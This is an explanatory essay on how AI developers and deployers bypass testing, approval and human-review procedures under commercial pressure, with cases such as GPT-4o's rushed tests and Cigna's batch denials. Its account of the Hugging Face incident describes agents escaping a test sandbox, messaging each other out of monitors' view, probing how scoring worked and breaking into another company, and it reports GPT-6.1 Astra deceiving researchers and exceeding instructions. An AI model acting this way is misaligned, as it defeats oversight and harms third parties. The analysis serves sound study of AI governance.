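# Why operating procedures for AI systems are bypassed under commercial pressure, and how to make them binding

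## What are standard operating procedures and separation of duties, and when do they bind?

A standard operating procedure is a written sequence of steps that an organisation requires for a recurring task. Laboratories have them for taking samples, airlines for preparing aircraft, and banks for sending money. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) write them for testing, approving, changing and monitoring their systems. These procedures often include a separation of duties, a rule that the person who does the work cannot also approve it. Both slow people down, and the pressure to skip them grows when a company faces a release date, a rival's launch or a savings target. Whether people still follow them then depends a good deal on who has the power to set them aside.

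Most of the reasons for writing a procedure down are mundane. EPA (2007), a US Environmental Protection Agency guide to preparing written procedures, covers routine management tasks as well as technical ones. EPA's *Quality Management* page lists benefits of using procedures consistently, including fewer errors, less effort, training material, and data that others can compare and the agency can defend. Defensibility matters most for a disputed AI release, because a written procedure lets an outsider compare what people did with what they had committed to do.

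GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office's rulebook for federal agencies, distinguishes policies, which state what management expects, from procedures, which are the actions that carry policies out. The best-known documents in AI safety are policies. A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published one in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), a review of the evidence by independent experts. A framework may promise that no model will be released before tests for, say, help with biological weapons. A procedure still has to specify who runs those tests, on which version of the model, for how long, and who reads the results.

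### The procedures that matter for AI

A developer trains AI models and a deployer uses them in its own products or operations; one company can be both. Before release, a developer runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluation might measure whether a model can break into a computer network, or how often a persistent user can persuade it to break its rules. The developer may describe its tests and safeguards in a system card, the report it publishes with the model. Release approval is a separate procedure in which somebody reads the results and decides whether the model may be released and under what limits.

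Developers and deployers keep changing live systems. A new model version, a reworded instruction, a looser filter or a new tool connection can each alter behaviour that earlier tests covered. Ordinary information technology has the same problem and an established procedure for handling it. Under GAO's standards, staff authorise, document and test each change, and someone independent reviews it.

Deployers are mostly responsible for human review of AI decisions. For example, a bank that uses a model to sort loan applications may require an employee to look at every refusal before the customer receives it. Monitoring means that staff or software check the system for faults and misuse while it is in use, and alert someone who can act.

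Accountants would call the tests and approvals preventive controls, and monitoring a detective control. GAO tells managers to consider prevention first, and notes that detection is effective only if the correction comes in time. Some AI releases cannot be corrected in time, because a developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers but cannot recall files that the public has already downloaded.

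### A model release in five steps

Consider an invented developer with a new model almost ready for sale. Its release procedure takes about four weeks and has five steps:

1. Run the evaluations. Testers put the version that customers will receive through a fixed set of tests.
2. Rate the risk. An analyst compares the results with the thresholds in the company's safety framework and rates the model low, medium or high.
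3. Test the safeguards. A group of specialists tries to get past the filters and refusals that are supposed to contain the risk.
4. Write a recommendation. The release manager sets out the results, the rating and any remaining doubts, and recommends release, release with limits, or delay.
5. Obtain approval from someone outside the product team. An approver who does not answer to the head of product reads the recommendation and decides.

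The order of the steps matters because each one uses the results of earlier ones. For example, a risk rating made before the evaluations is a guess. It also matters where duties are separated, because everyone in steps 1 to 4 may work for the head of product, and the approver in step 5 knows the model mainly through a document they wrote. A company could design a better procedure, but this simple version is enough to show where things go wrong.

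### Why a second person

Separation of duties is much older than computing. *Interesting facts about Internal Auditing*, a page from the City of Springfield's audit office, places its probable origin before the fifteenth century, among auditors whom kings and merchants employed to catch theft. That page is weak evidence for a medieval date, and the firmer professional record starts much later. *Internal control* (Hay, 1993) traces the definitions that accounting bodies adopted in four English-speaking countries. In 1936 the American Institute of Accountants defined "internal check and control" as the measures inside a company that safeguard its cash and other assets and check the clerical accuracy of its bookkeeping. In 1949 the institute widened the definition to include operational efficiency and adherence to managers' policies. Critics objected that the wider wording could increase auditors'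 legal liability, and in 1958 the profession again limited the auditor's main concern to accounting controls. An AI release procedure is internal control in the broad 1949 sense, because its purpose is to make staff follow a policy rather than to safeguard cash.

In bookkeeping, one clerk typically enters a payment, another approves it, and a third person later checks the accounts against the bank's records. Under Iowa State University's *Segregation of Duties* policy, nobody should be able to initiate, approve and review the same action. Banks call this the "four-eyes principle". Supervisory standards published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) call for separating the functions of committing a bank to a deal, paying out its money and accounting for the result. Double signatures and joint control of assets are related safeguards.

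Computing adopted separation of duties and built it into software. *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as the principle that no user should have enough privileges to misuse a system alone. Software can enforce this in two ways. Static enforcement defines conflicting roles, so that a user with the role "prepares payments" can never also hold the role "authorises payments". Dynamic enforcement applies when someone uses the system. Under a two-person rule, for example, any authorised user may start an operation, but only a different authorised user can complete it. Static enforcement suits a company with fixed departments, while dynamic enforcement suits a small team whose members take turns at each other's work, as software engineers do when they review each other's code.

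Separation of duties guards against error and self-interest in different ways. It guards against error by having a second person check the work separately. If each person overlooks one serious mistake in ten, and their lapses are unrelated, both will miss the same mistake about one time in a hundred. That independence is hard to achieve. A checker who reads only the first person's summary will tend to miss whatever it leaves out, and the rate at which both miss a mistake then rises back towards one in ten.

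Separation of duties guards against self-interest by preventing one person from completing a task alone. GAO names three circumstances that often accompany fraud: an incentive or pressure, an opportunity, and an attitude that lets people justify the act to themselves. Separating duties removes much of the opportunity but does not reduce the pressure. The same reasoning applies to people who rush a model's release, though most of them are not committing fraud. Even an honest product manager is badly placed to judge whether a worrying test result is a fluke if their bonus depends on a June launch.

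Separation of duties can fail when two people act together, so GAO says it cannot absolutely prevent managers from overriding controls. NIST's catalogue of security controls likewise claims only that the rule reduces the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". Under commercial pressure, the rule can fail even without collusion. If the checker's bonus depends on the same June launch, both people will favour going ahead. To address this, BIS says that supervisors assessing the independence of a bank's control staff should consider, for example, whether those staff's pay is set separately from the business lines they oversee.

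Separation of duties is meant to take time. The second person has to be available, understand the work well enough to judge it, and be able to ask questions while the work waits. A check that never delays anything probably gives the second person no chance to object. GAO accepts that some organisations have too few people to divide every task, and tells their managers to design other controls to cover the risk. A ten-person AI company could fairly say it is too small, but a company with several thousand staff would find that harder to argue.

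### Five forms of bypass

A bypass is any departure that defeats a procedure's purpose. It takes five main forms, and the invented release can illustrate each of them.

A company skips a step if its product team retrains the model two days before launch to fix a fault and nobody repeats the evaluations. The file still shows step 1 as complete, but the evaluations covered only the earlier version, which customers will not use.

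*Shortening a step.* The specialists in step 3 normally have ten working days to attack the safeguards. This time they get three, so they try the quick attacks and skip the long conversations in which the filters are most likely to fail.

An approver may sign off without checking. For example, the approver receives a sixty-page recommendation at six in the evening, with the launch announcement due the next morning, and approves it ten minutes later.

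A waiver, which is formal permission to depart from a procedure in a particular case, can become routine. The company grants one so that a minor update can go out without step 3 while the specialists are away. Staff cite it as a precedent for the next update, and a year later they attach the waiver form to every update, including major ones.

Managers can bypass the procedure by rewriting a rule. Suppose the model is rated "high", and the procedure forbids releasing such a model without safeguards that would take months to build. The managers raise the threshold for "high" so that the same results count as "medium", and everyone then follows all five steps exactly.

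An auditor could find some of these more easily than others. A skipped or shortened step leaves a gap in the dates or the test logs, but approval without checking can leave a complete record with every signature in place. A rewritten rule is even harder to detect, because an auditor who compares conduct with only the current text will find full compliance. The auditor would also need the old text and the date the results came in.

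A company can depart from a procedure without bypassing it. Tests go out of date, and dropping a useless one doesn't defeat the procedure's purpose. A revision deserves more trust if the company made it before anyone knew the results it would affect, and for reasons that would apply equally to a model with no launch date. People can still disagree in good faith about whether a particular change is a bypass.

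### Degrees of binding

A procedure is binding if the people who want to proceed cannot set it aside alone, or can do so only at a cost greater than the gain. The second condition can be written roughly as an inequality. Let *G* be the gain from a bypass, *C* the cost to those responsible if they are found out and made to pay, and *p* the probability that this happens. For people who weigh only these things, the procedure binds when *p* × *C* is greater than *G*. Suppose that launching a month early is worth $10 million, the penalty for skipping the evaluations is $50 million, and the chance of paying it is one in ten. The expected cost is $5 million, so the procedure does not bind. It would bind if the early launch were worth only $2 million. Commercial pressure can therefore stop a procedure from binding by raising *G*, even if the text of the procedure stays the same.

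Procedures can therefore be more or less binding. The degrees form a ladder, and step 5 of the invented release, the outside approval, can illustrate each rung in turn.

The least binding kind of procedure is a statement of intent, such as a company writing on its website that someone independent reviews every model before release. Anyone inside the company can ignore it, and the only consequence is some embarrassment if the public finds out.

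The next case is a rule that managers enforce. Step 5 is in the staff handbook, and an engineer who releases a model without approval faces discipline. This binds the engineer but hardly binds the managers who enforce it, and they are often the ones who answer for the launch date. GAO calls this danger management override and treats it as a separate risk. In accounting, Hay cites an American commission of the 1980s which found that some fraudulent financial reports involved transactions that management controlled directly, outside the system of accounting controls.

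A software block is stronger than a rule that managers enforce. The release system will not send the model to customers until a second person, from outside the product team, has recorded an approval. GAO considers automated controls generally more reliable because they are less open to human error. The system should refuse by default, and every route to the customer has to pass through it, including the route for emergency fixes. If the block's administrator can assign the approver's role at the request of the head of product, the company is again relying on managers to enforce the rule. NIST wants the staff who administer access controls kept away from audit functions for much the same reason.

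The next level up is an outside checker. A person or body counts as independent only if its pay, promotion, budget and access do not depend on those whose work it checks. A testing firm that the developer hires, and can decline to hire again, only partly meets this condition. The checker's powers also matter. A checker who can only write a report discourages a bypass but leaves the decision with those who want the release. Stop authority, the recognised power to halt a release against their wishes, takes that decision away from them.

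A procedure binds most strongly when it is a legal duty with penalties, which no one in the company can waive. Banks already have such a duty, since the BIS standards call for laws, regulations or the supervisor to require adequate internal controls, including separation of functions. American companies in general came partly under such a duty in 1977. Hay recounts that, after findings that more than 400 of them had made questionable or illegal payments, Congress wrote the accountants' own definition of internal accounting control into the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act.

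The rungs are ordered by how many people would have to agree before a company could set the procedure aside, and how distant those people are. This order does not always match how strongly the rungs bind. A law with no inspections and a fine smaller than a day's revenue may bind less than a well-made software block. Different steps of a procedure can also be on different rungs. A statute might require the approval in step 5 while only the handbook requires the evaluations in step 1. The approver would then exercise a legal power based on tests that the product team was free to cut short.

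## How far do AI developers depart from their own procedures?

AI developers have skipped, shortened or reinterpreted steps in their own procedures in several documented cases since 2024. They have also followed their procedures in a few cases where doing so was expensive. Nobody outside the companies knows how often either happens.

### GPT-4o and the one-week test

In the summer of 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that it would rigorously test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. It then wrote a testing protocol for catastrophic risks as part of its Preparedness Framework. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was its first big chance to apply the protocol. In a Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said safety staff had felt pressure to hurry the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of them said,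 "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and testers fitted the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees.

OpenAI's spokesperson denied this, saying the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said a week was enough to complete the tests, though the timing had been "squeezed". His team had held rehearsals and lined up human evaluators in several cities. In April it had also agreed with company leaders that, if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

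This step was shortened. It was also bypassed if a longer test would have found something, but neither side's account establishes whether it would have. The fallback counts in OpenAI's favour because it let the company keep its date without releasing a model that had failed. However, it didn't give the people who had to read the results more time. The preparedness team warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that receives the risk scores and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have limited time to analyse the results. OpenAI later committed to allowing more time.

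### Missing reports and disputed wording

Google's best-known departure was launching Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing a safety report. At the White House in July 2023, it had pledged to publish a report on every major public model more powerful than the current state of the art, covering safety evaluations, limitations and the results of adversarial testing. It made similar promises to the G7 countries that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. When Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, it called it its most capable model yet. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the model still had no system card, which Google calls a "model card", on 9 April. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", an answer the company had first given a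 week earlier. It did not say whether the British or American government institutes had examined the model.

Google had skipped a step, at least temporarily. If its reply was accurate, customers received a tested model, but outsiders who wanted to check the tests lost out. Nolan and Kahn note that OpenAI similarly published the system card for its Deep Research product weeks after the launch.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is accused of something more serious. In August 2025 it published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9%. The account comes from Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the records of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks companies' safety policies. xAI's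 justification was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for models that act on their own, as coding models often do.

Somebody had run the evaluation, since there was a score, but xAI set aside its consequence. The case therefore looks most like a waiver that the company granted to itself. It would have been an ordinary application of the rule if xAI had adopted a written exemption for coding models before anyone knew the score, but Gallagher reports no such exemption.

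In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards at that level against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The company called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The analysts Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the safeguards would depend on a capability that the company says it has no robust way to evaluate. The closest form of bypass is rewriting a rule, although here the text stayed the same and only its interpretation was disputed.

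Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project, a watchdog, that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When the Midas Project asked again, Google said it had also done further evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, Google had at first offered evaluations of one model as evidence about another, though if the further evaluations were adequate, it was late only in publishing.

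Gallagher chose these cases to support an argument for independent standards. In the same article, Gallagher criticises Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for removing a commitment to pause from its policy.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most fully documented case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were working as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a set of problems that measures how well a model can exploit security flaws.

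In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) described a "highly isolated environment". Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer, with no direct access to the internet. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop customers from using them for hacking, so isolation was the main protection.

Monitoring was less consistent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that software read the models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these evaluations. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI said it had always monitored its agents closely, but only for the "highest risk workloads". It is hard to see why a hacking test with the filters off fell outside that category. However, OpenAI gave all these descriptions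 after the incident, so they cannot show that staff broke an existing written rule.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in May, in an internal service that supplied their software packages. Later that month some of them used the service to reach the internet, and an internal team saw signs of both the notes and the internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

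The service failed on 4 July under the load of the agents' activity. The next day, staff discovered that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. The leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that a message board existed or understand why it mattered. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents had internet access again the following day, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

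Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's staff did not start shutting the evaluation down until 19 July, when an alert about odd activity inside the company prompted them to do so. On 20 July they connected that activity to the Hugging Face attack. Twenty-two days had passed since the June alert. OpenAI's public statement of 21 July credited its security team with finding the activity and did not mention the June alert, which appears in the technical report of 26 August.

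OpenAI concluded that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. It also estimated that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had by then used hindsight to tune its review tools to this kind of behaviour. The test itself was part of the problem, because no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

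OpenAI also let two staff members of METR, an AI research organisation, and one from Redwood Research investigate at the company for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. OpenAI had at first said the agents were looking for the test's solutions, but the investigators found that many could already produce the required answers and were probably trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

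METR took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could cover and could redact non-public information. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls in the drafting. The bigger limitation is that METR studied what the agents did, but not the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's own investigation, so the public account of why staff let the June run continue comes from OpenAI. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) criticises those limits and counts several missed chances to spot the activity, beginning in late May.

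Switching off the filters was an exception with a defensible purpose, and agents rather than staff defeated the isolation. The decisions to let the June run continue and to restart the evaluations on 7 July come closest to a bypass of procedure. Both resemble approval without adequate checking, since people who could have stopped the work let it go on without understanding what their colleagues had already seen. OpenAI's account doesn't give a deadline or saving as a reason for either decision, so the incident is good evidence of weak stop authority but much weaker evidence about commercial pressure.

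OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

### Models without their public safeguards

The Hugging Face test was not unusual in running models with fewer protections than customers get. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a September briefing at which Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, said that models inside laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that developers had not deployed internal safeguards. He called this "potentially a factor" in recent incidents but did not point to a specific case.

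That evidence would be thin on its own, but the companies have confirmed parts of it. OpenAI said it had intentionally left its safeguards off in the Hugging Face evaluation. Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had hacked three companies during testing while running without the monitoring and filters used on public versions. In late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

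It is reasonable to leave out a filter that blocks hacking when testing a model's hacking ability, because the filter would spoil the test. That reason does not justify leaving out monitoring that doesn't block anything. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and evaluations where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

Chan also suggested that the evaluations published before a release may not represent the settings where developers have used the model. Procedures built around release can miss this use. The model that drove the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a release approval like step 5 in the invented example would not have applied to it.

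### Procedures that held

OpenAI also provides the best examples of a company pausing work. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August it said it had paused some training for two weeks.

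OpenAI did pause training, but reports that a "critical" rating caused the pause are only partly right. OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face incident and, separately, Astra's capabilities as reasons for tightening its safeguards. In early August, it said only that it could not rule out the critical level. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on 3 September that OpenAI had rated the model critical by the time it came out as GPT-6 Astra. The company limited the most powerful cyber functions to a small group of trusted testers.

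OpenAI said the pause brought "significant cost and delays to frontier research", and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that days before the announcement its main rival, Anthropic, had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The pause is therefore evidence that a developer can stop under commercial pressure. But it came a few weeks after a very public failure, which had raised the cost of a second incident in the earlier inequality. A company without a recent scandal might behave differently.

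A delay does not guarantee a safe model either. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. But the UK's AI Security Institute later found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. The two tests measured different things, and the quality of the procedure's tests limited its effectiveness.

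At the end of September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October that it expected to be much better at working without human help. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed the same day that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It also went beyond what users had asked without checking back for further instructions. In internal tests, it did not follow instructions and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, according to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

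OpenAI cancelled Astra 6.1 a day before DevDay, its annual developer conference. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and that there were signs investors disliked the talk of safety problems. Jackson doesn't give a figure for the financial cost. OpenAI plans to build later versions on the same base model, so it lost a launch and some time but kept much of what it had paid for. Jackson expected some people to call the cancellation a publicity stunt, but thought investors' nervousness made it less likely to be one.

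It is harder to tell whether a binding procedure produced this result or managers simply made a good decision, because OpenAI has released little about the threshold or the tests. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the halt but said outsiders need a way to determine how such decisions are made. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted that the disclosures do not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Jackson objects to letting a company with a financial reason to release a model decide whether to release it. On the ladder of binding, the cancellation looks like a rule that managers enforced at some cost but could presumably have relaxed.

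The following month, in October 2026, Anthropic reported on unintended actions by its models during evaluations and internal use, and suspended live internet access for its evaluations. This probably makes some tests less realistic, but it removes a route to outside systems, so less depends on somebody recognising an alert and acting on it.

### What the record can show

The public record probably omits bypasses that leave no victim, missing document or unhappy employee. Approval without checking is the clearest example. The known cases were easier to discover. Anonymous staff described the GPT-4o tests, anybody could see that Gemini's card was missing, and a watchdog compared Grok's score with xAI's published limit. The Hugging Face attack had a victim with its own security team. Ordinary compliance is almost as hard to see as a hidden bypass, because few people report a test that finishes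 on time and delays nothing.

These cases show that several leading developers have bypassed their procedures, but not how often. Half a dozen disputed releases would be far more alarming out of ten than out of several hundred. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. That count doesn't measure bypass, because a model can misbehave even when staff have followed every step. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Working out how often staff bypass a procedure would also require a log of all the releases and test runs to which it applied, including those where nothing went wrong.

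## How far do organisations that use AI depart from theirs?

By their own account, employees often break their employers' rules on AI. A developer's release approval involves a few people and leaves records, but anyone at an organisation that uses AI can break a rule by pasting a document into a chatbot on their phone. Researchers have therefore mostly had to ask people what they do.

### Staff who use AI against the rules

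The University of Melbourne led the largest survey, KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. More than 32,000 of them were workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*). KPMG (2025) reports that almost half of the employees who used AI admitted to using it in ways that broke their organisation's policies. Some 48% had put company information, such as financial or customer data, into a public AI tool, and 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. These figures include people who had done so only rarely.

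Such behaviour was most common where the rules were strictest. Among employees whose organisation had banned generative AI (tools such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code), 67% reported it, against 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. Outright bans may be ineffective, as KPMG suggests, but this comparison is weak evidence for that. The questions went only to people who use AI at work, so they missed employees who obeyed a ban by not using AI. The 33% figure also makes sense only if the measure includes conduct that breaks no policy, such as uploading company data where no rule forbids it, which may still be unwise.

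The survey offers a little evidence about pressure. Almost half of employees worried about being left behind if they did not use AI, and those who felt more strain at work tended to use it more carelessly. The correlation was modest (0.31) and does not show whether the strain or the careless use came first. The answers are also about two years old, and AI tools have changed a good deal since.

For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues put similar questions to the people who are supposed to enforce the rules. Between December 2025 and April 2026, they interviewed 32 executives, managers and other senior staff at 27 Australian organisations that run communications, energy, and water and sewerage services. All but one organisation reported unapproved use of AI. The exception said it had avoided this by blocking the tools early. That may be right, but interviewees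 elsewhere warned that blocking pushes staff onto personal devices, where their employer cannot see what they do.

Most of the reasons interviewees gave were practical. Staff wanted to save time on drafting and summarising, and approved tools arrived late, cost money or did less. Some managers knew about the unapproved use and let it continue, which amounted to an unwritten waiver. One said, "we'll probably block it after we've given them a corporate-sanctioned version". Staff uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and regulatory submissions, and at one organisation the software that monitors for data leaks raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Interviewees had seen no catastrophic harm, and many treated this as a reason for tolerance. Sociologists call this normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from a rule because nothing bad has visibly followed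 from it.

Suppliers can also bypass an approval procedure without any employee breaking a rule. Several interviewees described suppliers switching on AI features in software that the organisation had already assessed and approved. As with the invented developer that retrained its model after the evaluations, the approval then applies only to an earlier version of the product.

These interviews are better evidence of how unapproved use arises than of how common it is. Senior staff described what they had seen or suspected, and one interviewee's estimate of "close to 80 or 90% of people" was a guess. The researchers recruited through professional networks in three sectors and did not aim for a representative sample. Interviewees reported no unapproved use of AI agents, though some admitted that they could not see everything their administrators installed.

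Even security specialists don't always follow their own advice on AI. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people at 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. All worked in security operations centres, the teams that watch for cyberattacks, but only seven were analysts. The rest were engineers, managers and specialists who test defences by attacking them. Nearly all recommended having a model look up relevant documents before it answers, to reduce errors, but only one reported using such a system. Some proposed training models further on security data, but none had done it. They also advised running models on the organisation's own machines, yet 19 of them reported using commercial cloud services in their security work.

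Most of this gap is between advice and practice rather than between procedure and practice. A safeguard that a participant recommends in an interview may never have been a rule at their workplace, and several participants said their teams lacked the data or expertise for further training. Employees clearly bypassed a procedure in one case, where a security chief reported that they forwarded data to private email accounts to enter it into ChatGPT.

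Most interview participants favoured human review of AI output, but a few admitted that they did not always verify it. One manager expected reviews to lapse gradually, as people skip one because the tool has been working well and then skip another. Many participants also described competitive pressure to adopt the tools before their doubts were settled. The sample was small, mostly Western European and probably keener on AI than the profession as a whole. As Thurner and colleagues acknowledge, participants may also have overstated how carefully they check.

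### Human review in name only

If an organisation that promises human review of every automated decision takes on more cases without adding staff, its reviewers have less time for each one. Eventually they can do little except confirm what the software proposed. Monthly targets for cleared cases add to the pressure to review quickly. Reviewers still sign every case, so the records look complete.

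The US health insurer Cigna is an extreme example that predates the current generation of AI. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, obtained internal records of a system called PXDX, which Cigna had adopted more than a decade earlier. The system flagged tests and procedures that did not match a list of the conditions for which Cigna would pay, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. Former employees said the doctors did not open the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said they signed about fifty denials in ten seconds.

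Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, the work would have required 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February. Even working on nothing else for 40 hours a week, that doctor could have spent only about ten seconds on each. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared these cases.

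The savings depended on quick reviews. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims than to contest them. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, its staff estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, which is less than a full review could have cost. Cigna added the test. It also expected only 5% of patients to appeal PXDX denials, so patients were likely to challenge few of its errors.

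Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that a denial after treatment did not keep anyone from getting care. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the system's development, argued that it only identified claims that Cigna was entitled to reject. But the required review exists to catch errors like the denial of one patient's $350 vitamin D test. He eventually won his appeal when an outside doctor read his record and found the test medically necessary.

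A former executive said Cigna's lawyers had approved the system, but Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors would find it difficult to comply with state law if they were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output. Patients sued in July 2023. Crooks and Liars (2023), a political blog, quotes their complaint, which alleges an "improper scheme" to deny claims automatically and a breach of California competition law. One plaintiff's doctor had referred her for an ultrasound because of a suspected risk of ovarian cancer. Neither the complaint nor the regulator's conditional answer establishes that Cigna broke the law.

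### New York City's hiring law

In July 2023 New York City's Local Law 144 began requiring annual independent audits for racial and gender bias from employers that use certain automated tools to choose among candidates for jobs or promotion. These employers must also publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators looked for evidence of compliance at 391 employers soon afterwards and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates.

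The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their use of a tool. *Null Compliance* takes its title from the resulting problem that outsiders who find no audit cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is not covered by it.

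An employer can therefore avoid the audit by claiming that its recruiters give other factors at least as much weight as the score. If the recruiters actually accept the score every time, the human review that justifies the exemption exists in name only, and job applicants have no way of finding out.

Employers also have a reason not to publish. The study puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost far more, and an unfavourable audit might help somebody bring one. The audits divide each group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often, and a ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign in American discrimination cases. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been mostly fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private.

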